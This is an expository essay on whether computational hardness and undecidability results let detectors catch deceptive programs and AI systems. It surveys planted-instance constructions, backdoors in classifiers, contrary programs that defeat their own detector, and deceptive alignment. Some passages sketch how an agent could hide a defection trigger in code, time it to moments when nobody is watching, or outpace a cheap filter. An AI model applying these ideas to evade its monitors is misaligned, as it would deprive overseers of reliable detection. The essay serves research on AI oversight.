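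In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the tampering even after the mortgages have defaulted. There is also no known simple way for an honest bank to prove that its random-looking portfolio contains no cluster.

A commenter on the CITP post made almost the same objection to hardness theorems as the critics. People solve many NP-complete problems in practice, the commenter wrote, so the researchers should find out how long the search takes for real CDOs. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, conceded that they hadn't studied real derivatives in detail, but answered that their assumption concerns average-case hardness. If it is true, he wrote, the problem is "hard on exactly the instances that arise in this work". This answers the argument from typical cases well, but it relies on an unproved assumption instead of a worst-case theorem. If someone finds a better algorithm for planted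 clusters, the bank will have to plant smaller ones, and the buyers' loss will shrink.

### Derivatives that can't hide a cluster

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) shows that buyers can avoid searching for clusters by restricting the seller. A regulator, or the market, requires every seller to use the same published diagram of which slots belong to which CDO. The seller still decides which asset goes in each slot, including where to put the lemons. Buyers only check that the portfolio matches the diagram. Mathematicians can build a particular diagram and prove that it has no clusters, even though testing an arbitrary diagram for them may be intractable.

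The diagram is an expander graph, in which any small set of assets is spread over nearly as many CDOs as possible. Suppose each asset belongs to 100 CDOs and there are 10 lemons, so the lemons fill 1,000 places. If any 10 assets appear in at least 950 different CDOs, at most 50 of those places are in a CDO that already has a lemon, so at least 900 CDOs contain exactly one lemon, wherever the seller puts them. By Zuckerman's theorem, rearranging the lemons can then change the total value of any tranche, a slice of the CDOs' payouts, by at most 10% of the lemons' total cost.

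The theorem still applies when mortgage values, and therefore defaults, depend on shared factors such as the state of the economy. It doesn't remove the ordinary cost of lemons in the portfolio, and CDOs built from other CDOs remain an open problem.

The known constructions of such diagrams also give useful guarantees only in enormous markets. Suppose a market has a billion assets and a billion CDOs, with each asset in 1,000 CDOs. By Zuckerman's formulas, one choice of parameters limits the effect of rearranging lemons to about 35% of their total cost, but only for portfolios with at most two lemons. Random diagrams usually do much better, but nobody knows how to certify them efficiently.

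In Zuckerman's work, the seller loses its advantage even if the planted dense subgraph assumption holds, because it no longer controls the part of the instance where it could plant a cluster. A deceiver that relies on planted instances therefore needs that control as well as a one-way function.

### Primes with a hidden weakness

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem with the constants in their standards. Some encryption and signature systems rely on the discrete logarithm problem. For example, 5^6 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and the task is to recover the exponent 6 from 5, 8 and 23. With a prime of several hundred digits in place of 23, this seems intractable. Many users can safely share one prime, unless whoever proposed it chose one with a secret weakness.

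In *A Kilobit Hidden SNFS Discrete Logarithm Computation*, Fried, Gaudry, Heninger and Thomé (2016) showed that planting a hidden weakness in a prime was practical. They made a 1,024-bit prime that looked random and met the usual recommendations, but had a hidden structure that made discrete logarithms much easier for anyone who knew of it. They computed one in a little over two months on an academic cluster. They judged that detecting the structure from the prime alone was infeasible. They found no such prime in wide use, but this is weak evidence that none is in use if the structure is hard to detect.

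One remedy is to require verifiably random primes. The proposer derives the prime from a public source, such as the digits of π or a published seed, by a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat. This works even without a test for weak primes, because the proposer has little freedom to choose one.

How much freedom the seller keeps depends on how the assignment is generated. Zuckerman considers a similar remedy for CDOs, in which the seller assigns assets by applying a cryptographic function to the current time, but objects that the seller could try many different times, or rename the assets, until it got a profitable arrangement. If one arrangement in a million were bad enough, a seller that could try a few million would probably find one. Fixing the digits of π as the source removes that choice, but nobody has proved that those digits give a fair arrangement, whereas an expander comes with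 such a proof.

### Average-case hardness in place of NP-hardness

In a related result about AI, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the classifier. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles (puzzles that are quick to set but slow to solve) exist, then for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, and no efficient filter can tell certain harmful outputs from safe ones.

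None of the assumptions in these examples is known to follow from P ≠ NP. Factoring is probably not NP-hard. A complete list of a number's prime factors is a short proof of either answer to a question such as "does N have a factor between 1 and k?" If a problem with short proofs for both answers were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. The same reasoning applies to discrete logarithms. Finding the densest cluster in an arbitrary diagram is NP-hard, but the CDO buyers face a random diagram with a planted cluster, and no one has shown that this version is NP-hard. The 2011 magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes its assumption as more specialised than P ≠ NP.

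Ilango, Ren and Santhanam (2021) note in *Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices* that most known results about basing one-way functions on NP-hardness are negative. A proof that NP-hardness yields one-way functions would also rule out Heuristica, so the most direct kind of proof faces the obstacle that Bogdanov and Trevisan found.

The defenders' reply therefore needs average-case hardness on instances whose answers the deceiver knows. People already rely on that assumption whenever they use encryption.

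A proof that a detection problem is NP-hard usually shows that the problem is general enough to include planted instances. Because SAT is NP-complete, anyone can translate a planted instance of factoring or of Goldreich's function into a policy circuit, and the standard translations also convert the known answer. The proof doesn't show that these instances will be hard, or that a real agent could adopt such a policy.

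In Impagliazzo's Pessiland, some problems are hard on average, but no one can efficiently generate hard instances together with their answers. Ilango and colleagues also prove that certain hard distributions of SAT formulas can't exist in Pessiland. Their result covers 3-SAT formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable, at least 64. If some efficient program generates such formulas with nearly as much randomness as possible, and efficient algorithms do hardly better than guessing on them, then one-way functions exist. A deceiver could then make hard instances whose answers it knows, though not necessarily from the same formulas.

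Their main theorem is that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient program generates strings whose Kolmogorov complexity is hard to estimate on average. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The proof links this complexity to how often the efficient program outputs the string. Each frequent output has a short description, its position in a list of the frequent outputs, but most rare outputs have no short description. If one-way functions didn't exist, an efficient algorithm could estimate how often the program outputs a given string, for infinitely many string lengths, and so estimate the string's complexity. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every string, but whether one-way functions exist depends only on how hard it is to estimate for strings that an efficient program can generate.

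## Undecidability and programs that contradict their detector

Undecidability seems to give defenders of the hardness theorems a stronger position than NP-hardness does, because an NP-hard problem might still turn out to have a fast algorithm, but no discovery can make an undecidable problem decidable. Critics can still reply that typical instances are easy, and defenders can answer that a deceiver won't choose a typical one.

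### Rice's theorem

Most undecidability results about deception follow from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a semantic, non-trivial property for every program. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does with each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never deceives anyone" is semantic and non-trivial. "Has at most 100 lines" isn't semantic because it concerns only the program's text, and a computer can easily check it.

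The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. For any program M and any input w, one can write a new program that runs M on w and then, if M stops, deceives its user. If M never stops, the new program never reaches the deceptive step. A detector that labelled every program correctly would therefore reveal whether M stops on w, and no algorithm can do that for every M and w.

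*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to show that no algorithm can decide whether running an arbitrary program on an arbitrary input would harm humans. Their example program runs any given Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and harms people if the machine stops. They assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, must be able to run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it by blocking its actions exactly when those actions would harm humans. Engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but Alfonseca and colleagues think a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way.

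In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) consider a "judge" function that accepts or rejects any single output of an AI model. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every model, whether the judge would accept all of that model's outputs. They recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, because checking an arbitrary system afterwards may be impossible.

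People can still solve particular instances of an undecidable problem. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the n-state Turing machines that leave the most marks on a blank tape before halting. No single algorithm can recognise them for every n, but for any given n some algorithm can, and the complexity of these algorithms must grow without limit as n grows. When their paper appeared, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines halt. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024.

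### Most Turing machines fall off the tape

A theorem in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) supports the typical-case argument. For one common kind of Turing machine, a fast algorithm can correctly decide whether a machine halts in nearly all cases, and the share of n-state machines it handles approaches 100% as n grows.

These machines have a head that moves along a row of cells, reading and writing 0s and 1s. The head starts at the left end of the row, which continues forever to the right. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it runs off the row and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

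When all the rules are chosen at random, each is equally likely to send the head left or right. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, it keeps using new rules, so the head moves like a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off with probability 1. About half of all large machines fall off at the first step and another eighth at the third, and about 6,400 steps are enough for a 99% chance. If n is large enough, a machine is unlikely to return to an earlier state within that many steps.

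The algorithm runs the machine for up to n steps. If the machine halts or falls off the tape before it repeats a state, the algorithm returns the answer. Otherwise it leaves the case unresolved. Nearly all the machines it resolves fall off the tape, and very few do any interesting computation first.

The theorem therefore depends heavily on the tape having an end. Hamkins and Miasnikov say that their proof fails for the equally common machines whose tape is infinite in both directions, and they leave that case open. For those machines, they can guarantee an answer only for the about 13.5% that never halt because they have no rule leading to the halting state. This share is the limit of (n/(n+1))^(2n), or 1/e², as the number of states n grows.

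Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls results like this "an anomaly stealing the result". His example is a version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text is all spaces. This language can express everything C++ can, but a detector that only counts spaces decides halting for nearly all its programs.

A small change to the halting question can also change how often a detector must fail. In a language whose compiler ignores any text after the end of the program, most long programs are short programs followed by junk. Valmari proves that if the question is whether a program halts on empty input, a detector with a table of answers for the short programs can have a failure rate as low as one likes. If the question is whether a program halts when given its own text as input, the junk becomes part of the input,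 and every detector fails on at least some fixed share of programs for infinitely many program lengths.

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, try to avoid such accidents by considering only "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They prove that for each optimal language there is an ε > 0 such that every algorithm for the halting problem, including a randomised one, gives a wrong answer or none on at least a share ε of programs up to length n, for infinitely many n. Hard programs in these languages therefore do not become vanishingly rare as programs get longer. The argument that undecidability doesn't matter for typical programs thus depends on the language, and no one has shown that AI policies resemble random Turing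 machines with one-ended tapes.

Even on Turing machines, the hard cases don't become rare exponentially fast. Rybalov (2007), in *On the strongly generic undecidability of the Halting Problem*, showed that for both kinds of tape, no algorithm can decide halting on any set of machines whose share approaches 100% that quickly. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, extended the result to many other properties with an analogue of Rice's theorem.

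The proof, as Valmari describes it, pads a machine with extra states that it never enters. The padded machine behaves exactly like the original, whatever the rules for the extra states. If the original has k states, at least 1 in (4(n+1))^(2k) of all n-state machines are padded copies of it. This share shrinks more slowly than exponentially as n grows, but it can still be tiny. For a 1,000-state machine padded to a million states, the formula gives about 1 in 10^13,204. A random sample would almost certainly not include such a machine, but anyone who has the original can write down a padded copy.

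### A program that does the opposite

A deceiver can use a detector to build a program that defeats it, so it doesn't have to search for one. Fred Cohen, an early computer virus researcher, gave the best-known example in the 1980s. His program runs a virus detector on itself and spreads only if the detector reports that it isn't a virus. Melo and colleagues describe an AI model built the same way. It contains a copy of its verifier, runs the copy on its own code and gives an unacceptable output exactly when the verifier approves the model.

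A program can run a detector on its own code by reading that code from the computer's memory. If it can't read the code there, a standard construction lets it reproduce its own text. The deceiver also needs the detector's code, or some way to run the detector.

Emil Post showed in 1944 that counterexamples like these can be computed in a much more general setting. Suppose a program counts as deceptive if it ever defects, and a sound detector clears some of the programs that never defect. Post's method takes the detector's text and produces an honest program that the detector fails to clear. A deceiver can similarly construct the contrary program mechanically, with far less work than the corresponding procedure for SAT requires.

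The developer can then add the right answer for that program to the detector. Valmari points out that this always works, so no single program is hard for every detector. But the improved detector has its own contrary program, and so does the next one. As with the theorem about SAT solvers, the deceiver succeeds only by choosing the program after the developer has fixed the detector.

How much the deceiver gains depends on the label that the detector gives the contrary program:

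| Detector's answer | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | Behaves well | False alarm |
| "Honest" | Defects | Missed deception |
| "Unresolved" | Whatever its author chose for this case | Nobody clears it |
| No answer, ever | Waits forever and does nothing | Nobody clears it |

The deceiver benefits only if the detector labels its program "honest". A sound detector never gives Cohen's program that label, because the program would then defect and the label would be wrong. The construction can therefore only cause a sound detector to withhold the label from a program that may behave well.

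The developer loses little by refusing this program, since it behaves well only because nobody has cleared it, and few useful programs need to contain a copy of their own detector. The developer loses more by refusing ordinary honest programs that a sound detector can't resolve.

Randomising the detector gives limited protection. If the detector always stops, the program can check all the detector's possible coin flips to work out whether "honest" is at least as likely as not, and defect only if it is. The detector is then right at most half the time. A detector that never clears a deceptive program still avoids that mistake here, because its chance of answering "honest" is zero.

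### Detectors with more time than the program

The contrary program has to finish running the detector before it can do the opposite. Rice's theorem sets no limit on its running time, but real programs have deadlines and limited computing power.

Suppose a program may run for at most a million steps, and a detector needs ten steps to simulate each one. The detector can simulate the program's whole run on a given input in at most 10 million steps and check whether it defects. If the program tries to run this detector on itself, it reaches its step limit after completing at most a tenth of the detector's work, before it gets a label to contradict. If it then does nothing, the detector correctly labels it "honest", and if it is written to defect just before the limit, the detector finds the defection in its simulation.

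A program that can run for a million steps can defeat a detector that takes only 10,000. The program can run the detector, read the label and still have 990,000 steps left to do the opposite. Any detector that is right about every million-step program must therefore take roughly a million steps on at least some of them. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument in 1965 to prove that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

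A filter that needs little computing power is therefore more exposed to a deceptive AI agent than an audit that needs a lot. An agent that can run code might run a copy of a small filter thousands of times during one task, but it couldn't do the same with an audit that needs more computing power than the agent has.

Simulating one run shows only what the program does on one input. Deciding whether a time-limited program defects on some input is the same kind of problem as deciding this for the policy circuits discussed earlier. A time limit therefore removes the undecidability, but not the NP-hardness or any planted instances.

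Melo and colleagues make a similar point about finite computers. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so in principle one can find out everything it will ever do. They object that checking it would take a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on. This regress is less serious than it sounds, because a detector that simulates another program can itself be a short program, which people can inspect even if it needs enormous amounts of time and memory to run.

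Even with unlimited time, a short detector can't decide every case. Valmari shows that a detector that always correctly decides halting for programs of up to n characters must be at least about n characters long. This bound, adapted from an earlier result, applies only to detectors that never return "I don't know" for programs in that range. A short detector can be sound if it is allowed to return "I don't know".

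### Choosing programs that can be verified

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply objects that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while developers need to check only the ones they intend to use. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers can also write programs to be easier to verify, as engineers have done with operating systems.

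A commenter on the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives another example. Programming languages such as Coq and Idris accept a program only if an automatic check shows that it will halt. The halting problem remains undecidable, but anyone who writes in such a language avoids it, although the check also rejects some programs that would halt.

CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs isn't quite enough, because a single program can also pose an undecidable problem. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the harmful program is fixed and only its input varies. That input describes the Turing machine that the program will run. An agent that runs whatever code its users supply is similar in this respect.

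However, the program is impossible to classify in general because it harms people as soon as the supplied code stops. An agent could instead run the code in isolation, stop it after a fixed time and never take a forbidden action in response to the result. Developers could then verify the agent without predicting what the supplied code will do. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, arguing that a person with paper and pencil could carry out any program too but has reasons for choosing particular ones.

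Melo and colleagues suggest how such systems might work. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always halts. A language model that calls itself in a loop may not halt, but a counter can force it to stop. A filter can also run the judge on every output and replace any that the judge rejects with a harmless default. This guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and an accurate judge of deception is hard to build because a deceptive plan may look acceptable to anyone who checks it. Melo and colleagues concede that halting makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned, and that the resulting check may be intractable.

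CSER is right that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a superintelligent AI that people can prove safe. But its reply doesn't show that developers could build one. CSER says that programs may be too complex to predict in practice, and its examples of successful verification are ordinary software.

### Whether generality removes the choice

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that an AI can't be both general and certifiably safe for long. According to the paper, exhaustive search can check a fixed system in a fixed, finite environment, but a truly general AI will keep modifying itself, and no certificate can cover its later versions.

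The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. It considers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and that meet some technical conditions. For these rules, "the next version will be safe if and only if this one is" is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and it classifies such a system as narrow.

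A simple example shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with a whole number above 0, and the modification rule adds 1 to each answer, except that it turns 5 into 0. The rule makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always answers 5, and it meets the theorem's other conditions. But a program that always answers 6 will next always answer 7, then 8, and so on. It never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will always be safe. The theorem shows that no algorithm can make this prediction for every program, but someone may still be able to make it for a particular one.

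The paper also concedes that developers can escape the theorem by limiting the AI to a small, fixed set of permitted modifications, though this would reduce its capacity for self-improvement. They could also require a proof of safety before each action or change, but this would block safe ones whose proofs are too long to find or check. Generality therefore makes a verifiable design harder to achieve but does not rule it out. The difficulty could be decisive, since developers now produce their most capable models by training, which gives no such proofs.

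The paper also doesn't show that supervision must fail. It argues that an AI able to supervise a general AI must be just as general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But its theorem assumes that each supervisor modifies itself. A supervisor may need to be able to represent any program, but it can do that without changing its own code. For example, a fixed program can check proofs about an AI without becoming harder to verify each time the AI changes.

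Another theorem in the paper needs no self-reference and is closer to what a deceiver might do. It covers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approve any system that behaves well on all of them. Such a verifier isn't sound, because a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on the rest will always pass. The deceiver must know which inputs the verifier will use, so the theorem doesn't cover a verifier that reads the code, or one that picks its inputs at random after the deceiver has committed to a program. Random tests will still miss bad behaviour that is rare enough.

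## Limits on what a deceiver can choose

A one-way function lets a deceiver make hard instances, but the deceiver still has to present one to the detector and benefit from it. How easily the deceiver can do this depends on how much of the instance it controls.

A company that sells a finished program controls almost all of it, but an AI agent usually controls less. Its plans and answers have to do the job someone gave it, and it can influence its training only indirectly unless it helps write the code or the training data. The situations it meets come mostly from users and the outside world, though it may be able to change parts of them, for example by editing a file it will read later.

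### Hard instances that look ordinary

The instances that NP-hardness proofs build needn't resemble anything an honest agent would write. Suppose an agent wants to use factoring to hide a defection in a payroll program it is writing. It adds a line that multiplies two numbers from the input and compares the product with a stored 617-digit number. A reviewer could question why a payroll program needs that number without factoring it. The test would be even more conspicuous as a circuit, since multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about a million single-bit products.

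A hard instance is easier to hide where honest instances contain similar parts. For example, file-encryption software legitimately stores long, random-looking numbers. A hard instance may be even easier to hide in a large neural network, because nobody knows what the weights should look like. But an agent that wanted to hide one there would have to put it in its own weights, over which it has little control.

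The trigger must also appear in the policy's input. If a policy defects in one random situation out of 2^100, that situation will practically never arise by chance, so someone has to supply it. A human attacker who planted the trigger can type it in later. An AI agent without an accomplice needs a trigger that will occur without help, such as a sign that nobody is watching, and developers can test for such triggers by imitating them.

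### When the deceiver has the hard problem

A deceiver with limited control over the instance may itself have to solve a hard problem. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies a classifier made of two programs, Merlin and Arthur. Merlin receives a whole datapoint, such as an image, and selects one feature to pass to Arthur. Arthur receives only this feature and accepts or rejects it as evidence that the datapoint belongs to a certain class. An auditor wants to know whether the features are informative, because inspecting informative features reveals what the classifier's decisions depend on.

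The auditor can measure two scores. Completeness is the share of datapoints in the class for which Merlin convinces Arthur. Soundness is the share of datapoints outside the class for which no available feature would convince him. High scores usually mean that the features are informative, but Merlin and Arthur can sometimes collude to score well with uninformative ones.

In Wäldchen's example, the class contains four images with one letter each and one image with several digits. The images outside the class are four with one digit each and one with all four letters. Each letter appears once inside the class and once outside, so seeing a letter gives no information about the class. But if Merlin shows letters and Arthur accepts them, both scores are 4/5. With 99 letters and 99 digits, both are 99%.

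Wäldchen proves that finding the least informative features that still achieve given scores is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of choosing k points in a network so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes a datapoint outside the class, and each link becomes two datapoints inside it. For each link, Merlin can show an honest feature, found only in those two datapoints, or a misleading one, which also appears in the two outside datapoints that represent the link's endpoints. At the required soundness, Arthur can be wrong about at most k outside datapoints, so to use as many misleading features as possible, Merlin has to find the k points with the most links between them.

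This resembles the problem that protected the bank with its rigged derivatives. The bank built the portfolio and could plant a dense cluster in it, but Merlin and Arthur have to find one in data that someone else supplied. A deceiver that also supplied the data could plant a suitable set of features instead of searching for one.

Approximating the best deception is also hard, but the guarantee is weak. If a conjecture about finding dense clusters in random networks holds, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor much smaller than m^(1/8) of the best deception, where m is the number of features. For 100 million features, this factor is 10, ignoring constants. If the best deception lowered the features' precision (the share of datapoints with a feature that belong to the class) from 100% to 50%, one ten times weaker would lower it to 95%. The theorem doesn't rule out a deceiver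 that always achieves this.

Wäldchen also concedes that the result covers only the worst case. He notes that classification is NP-hard in the worst case too, yet machine learning succeeds on real data. The critics' objection therefore applies here as well, because a developer who relies on this theorem assumes that real datasets resemble the hard ones. Wäldchen suggests looking for an average-case version. He also points out that Merlin and Arthur must find a scheme on training data that still works on the auditor's test data.

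### Deception that is good enough

The deceiver in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* controls only its own moves. It plays the same game against an opponent for T rounds, and the opponent always chooses the response that would have earned the most against the deceiver's past moves. A pool player who loses on purpose before suggesting a bet exploits this kind of reasoning.

In the paper, play counts as non-deceptive if a player announces a fixed set of probabilities for its actions and keeps to them. The deception bonus is how much more the best sequence of actions earns than the best announced probabilities. It can be zero, for example if the opponent has one action that is best whatever the deceiver does.

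In another game from the paper, the deceiver wins a point if the two players choose different letters, a or b, and loses a point if they choose the same one. The opponent can also sit out, which earns it a tiny reward and the deceiver nothing. The best probabilities the deceiver can announce earn it 0. If it instead alternates between the letters, starting with b, the opponent chooses a in the first round, when all its options are tied. After that, the opponent sits out whenever the deceiver has played both letters equally often, and otherwise chooses the letter the deceiver has played more. The deceiver wins the first round and every even-numbered one, for a total of 501 points in 1,000 rounds.

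Other games require far more planning. In one, the deceiver can win a large prize only after making several of the opponent's running totals cancel exactly. The totals change in steps of different prime numbers. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the deceiver has to play 12,900 rounds without reward before it can win the prize in round 12,901.

The paper proves that it is NP-hard to find a sequence that earns any fixed fraction of the best payoff, or one that comes within T^α points of it for any fixed α between 0 and 1. Settling for a good enough deception therefore doesn't necessarily make the deceiver's problem easy, because in the worst games even a sequence that earns 1% of the best payoff may be too hard to find.

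But the theorem allows the number of actions to grow. If the deceiver has k actions and the opponent has l, an exact method takes about k² × l × T^k steps over T rounds. With three actions each and 1,000 rounds, that is 27 billion steps, which a computer can manage. With 20 actions each, it is 8 × 10^63. Another algorithm guarantees half the best payoff if the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent moves. Its running time is polynomial in the length of that memory if the number of actions is fixed.

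The deceiver doesn't always need to know which learning rule the opponent uses. If it has a list of possible rules, all with limited memory, it can try sequences designed for each and learn which work best. Over a long game, it earns at least about half the best payoff. This guarantee assumes the game includes a blank move, which earns both players nothing and lets the deceiver clear the opponent's memory.

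The researchers also simulated small games with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1, with 500 trials per setting. The average deception bonus was substantial in zero-sum games, where it grew with the number of actions, and consistently low in games where the players' interests could coincide. It rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both kinds.

These are typical cases in the critics' sense, and a computer can find the best deception in them. A deceiver that can choose its opponents or games will prefer easy ones, so the selection the defenders describe helps it here too. Hardness would protect a developer more reliably if the developer chose the game.

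### A backdoor with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the attacker almost complete control over a function but let chance choose when it misbehaves. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1. The function must come from an agreed class, such as small decision trees.
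2. Chance draws a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. It also gets a particular input to judge, because undetectable backdoors would make the task hopeless if the defender had only the function to judge.

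The random trigger prevents a simple trick. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that answers 1 on the trigger and a "backdoored" one that answers 1 somewhere else at random. This removes a backdoor rather than adding one. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input on which the function answers 0, and could only guess, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker can't use this trick if it has to choose the original function before the trigger is drawn at random.

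If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances depend on the class's VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which functions in the class can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to d × ε, but never less than 1/2, which the defender can achieve by guessing.

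To win, the defender predicts what a normal function would answer on the given input. It labels a random sample of inputs using the function it received, then trains a predictor on them. If the predictor and the function disagree on the given input, the defender counts a vote for a backdoor. It repeats the procedure with new samples and goes with the majority.

Suppose the VC dimension d is 100 and the backdoor may affect one input in a million. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, each with less than a 20% chance of including an input that the attacker changed. If a sample is clean, the predictor's chance of being wrong about a random input is at most 1 in 2,000 on average. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 99.8% of the time. If d were 10 million, the theorem would no longer guarantee anything better than guessing. This is a serious limitation for modern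 AI because, as Wäldchen notes, guarantees involving VC dimension aren't useful for networks with very many parameters.

The predictor in this proof takes exponential time, but the defender can replace it with any efficient learning algorithm for the class. So every class that is efficiently learnable from random examples has an efficient defence. The converse fails, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared random function. In that model, there is a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original.

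Decision trees are a more natural example of a defence that is easier than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many bits the tree reads on the given input.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−60. If f reads a bits of the trigger and f* reads b, those bits, at most a + b in total, determine both outputs. f and f* therefore also differ on every input that shares those bits with the trigger. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more in f with probability at most 1,000/2^30, which is less than one in a million. The backdoored tree f* therefore almost always reads more than 30 bits of the trigger, and the defender can reject on that basis.

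For logical circuits of polynomial size, the attacker wins if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. Once it knows the trigger, it makes a second circuit with a modified key that works everywhere except on the trigger. It stores the opposite answer for the trigger in this circuit and obfuscates the result. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. A random trigger therefore doesn't protect a defender with limited computing power if the attacker can choose any circuit.

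Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively while it detects signs of training and stops when they are absent. They admit that the analogy is flawed because such a system's trigger isn't chosen at random. It depends on the training data and the model's architecture, so the defender loses the assumption that made the positive results possible. They also find it unsatisfying to rely on learning for defence when a similar learning process produced the deceptive behaviour.

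They would prefer defences that examine how a function computes its answer, like the one for decision trees. Thomas Read found an example that shows one difficulty. His formula differs from a harmless one on only one of 2^n inputs, but on random inputs, every gate in it receives each possible pattern of signals at least 1/8 of the time. A defence therefore can't find the backdoor by looking for a gate that receives a very unusual pattern. The rare condition becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula.

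The attacker's advantage is also smaller in training than in the game. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though a trained model could easily be obscure in a less formal way. Developers can also inspect the whole training process, including the data. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with similar access would see the original key and could easily use it to find the trigger.

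### Noise after the deceiver's choice

Other theories of partial control concern computational problems in general. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks an instance and random noise then changes it slightly. Spielman and Teng (2001) introduced this approach in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* to explain the success of the simplex method, a standard way to maximise a quantity subject to linear constraints. The method is fast in practice, but many versions take exponential time on specially built examples.

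Let T(x) be the time an algorithm takes on input x, let |x| measure the size of the numbers in x, and let g be random noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The smoothed running time is

max over x of the average over g of T(x + σ|x|g)

As the noise level σ approaches 0, the adversary gains full control and the analysis becomes worst-case. When σ is very large, the noise outweighs the adversary's choice and the analysis becomes average-case. Spielman and Teng prove that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the problem size and 1/σ. Its hard instances are therefore so isolated that an adversary who aims at one will usually miss it because of the noise.

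Noise could also disrupt a planted instance. Suppose a policy contains the 829-bit number RSA-250, and noise flips each bit with probability 1%. The number survives unchanged only about once in 4,000 times. If it changes, the deceiver probably no longer knows any factors and so can't trigger the defection. But the deceiver can guard against this by storing nine copies of each bit and using the majority value. If the noise affects only the stored bits, the chance of any error in the number falls to about 1 in 100,000. Noise therefore helps the developer only if the deceiver can't build in this redundancy.

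In *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012), Bläser and Manthey propose a measure of an adversary's control that also works for problems without numerical noise. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over N possible instances, but no instance may have a probability above φ. If φ = 1, the adversary can pick any instance. If φ = 1/N, all instances are equally likely and the adversary has no control.

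Their definition counts an algorithm as efficient if its running times, each raised to some small fixed power, have an average that grows at most in proportion to n × N × φ. In a 100-bit instance, a deceiver that fixes 10 bits and leaves the rest to chance makes N × φ about 1,000, and one that fixes 50 makes it about 10^15. The definition therefore guarantees polynomial time only while the number of bits the deceiver fixes grows no faster than log n.

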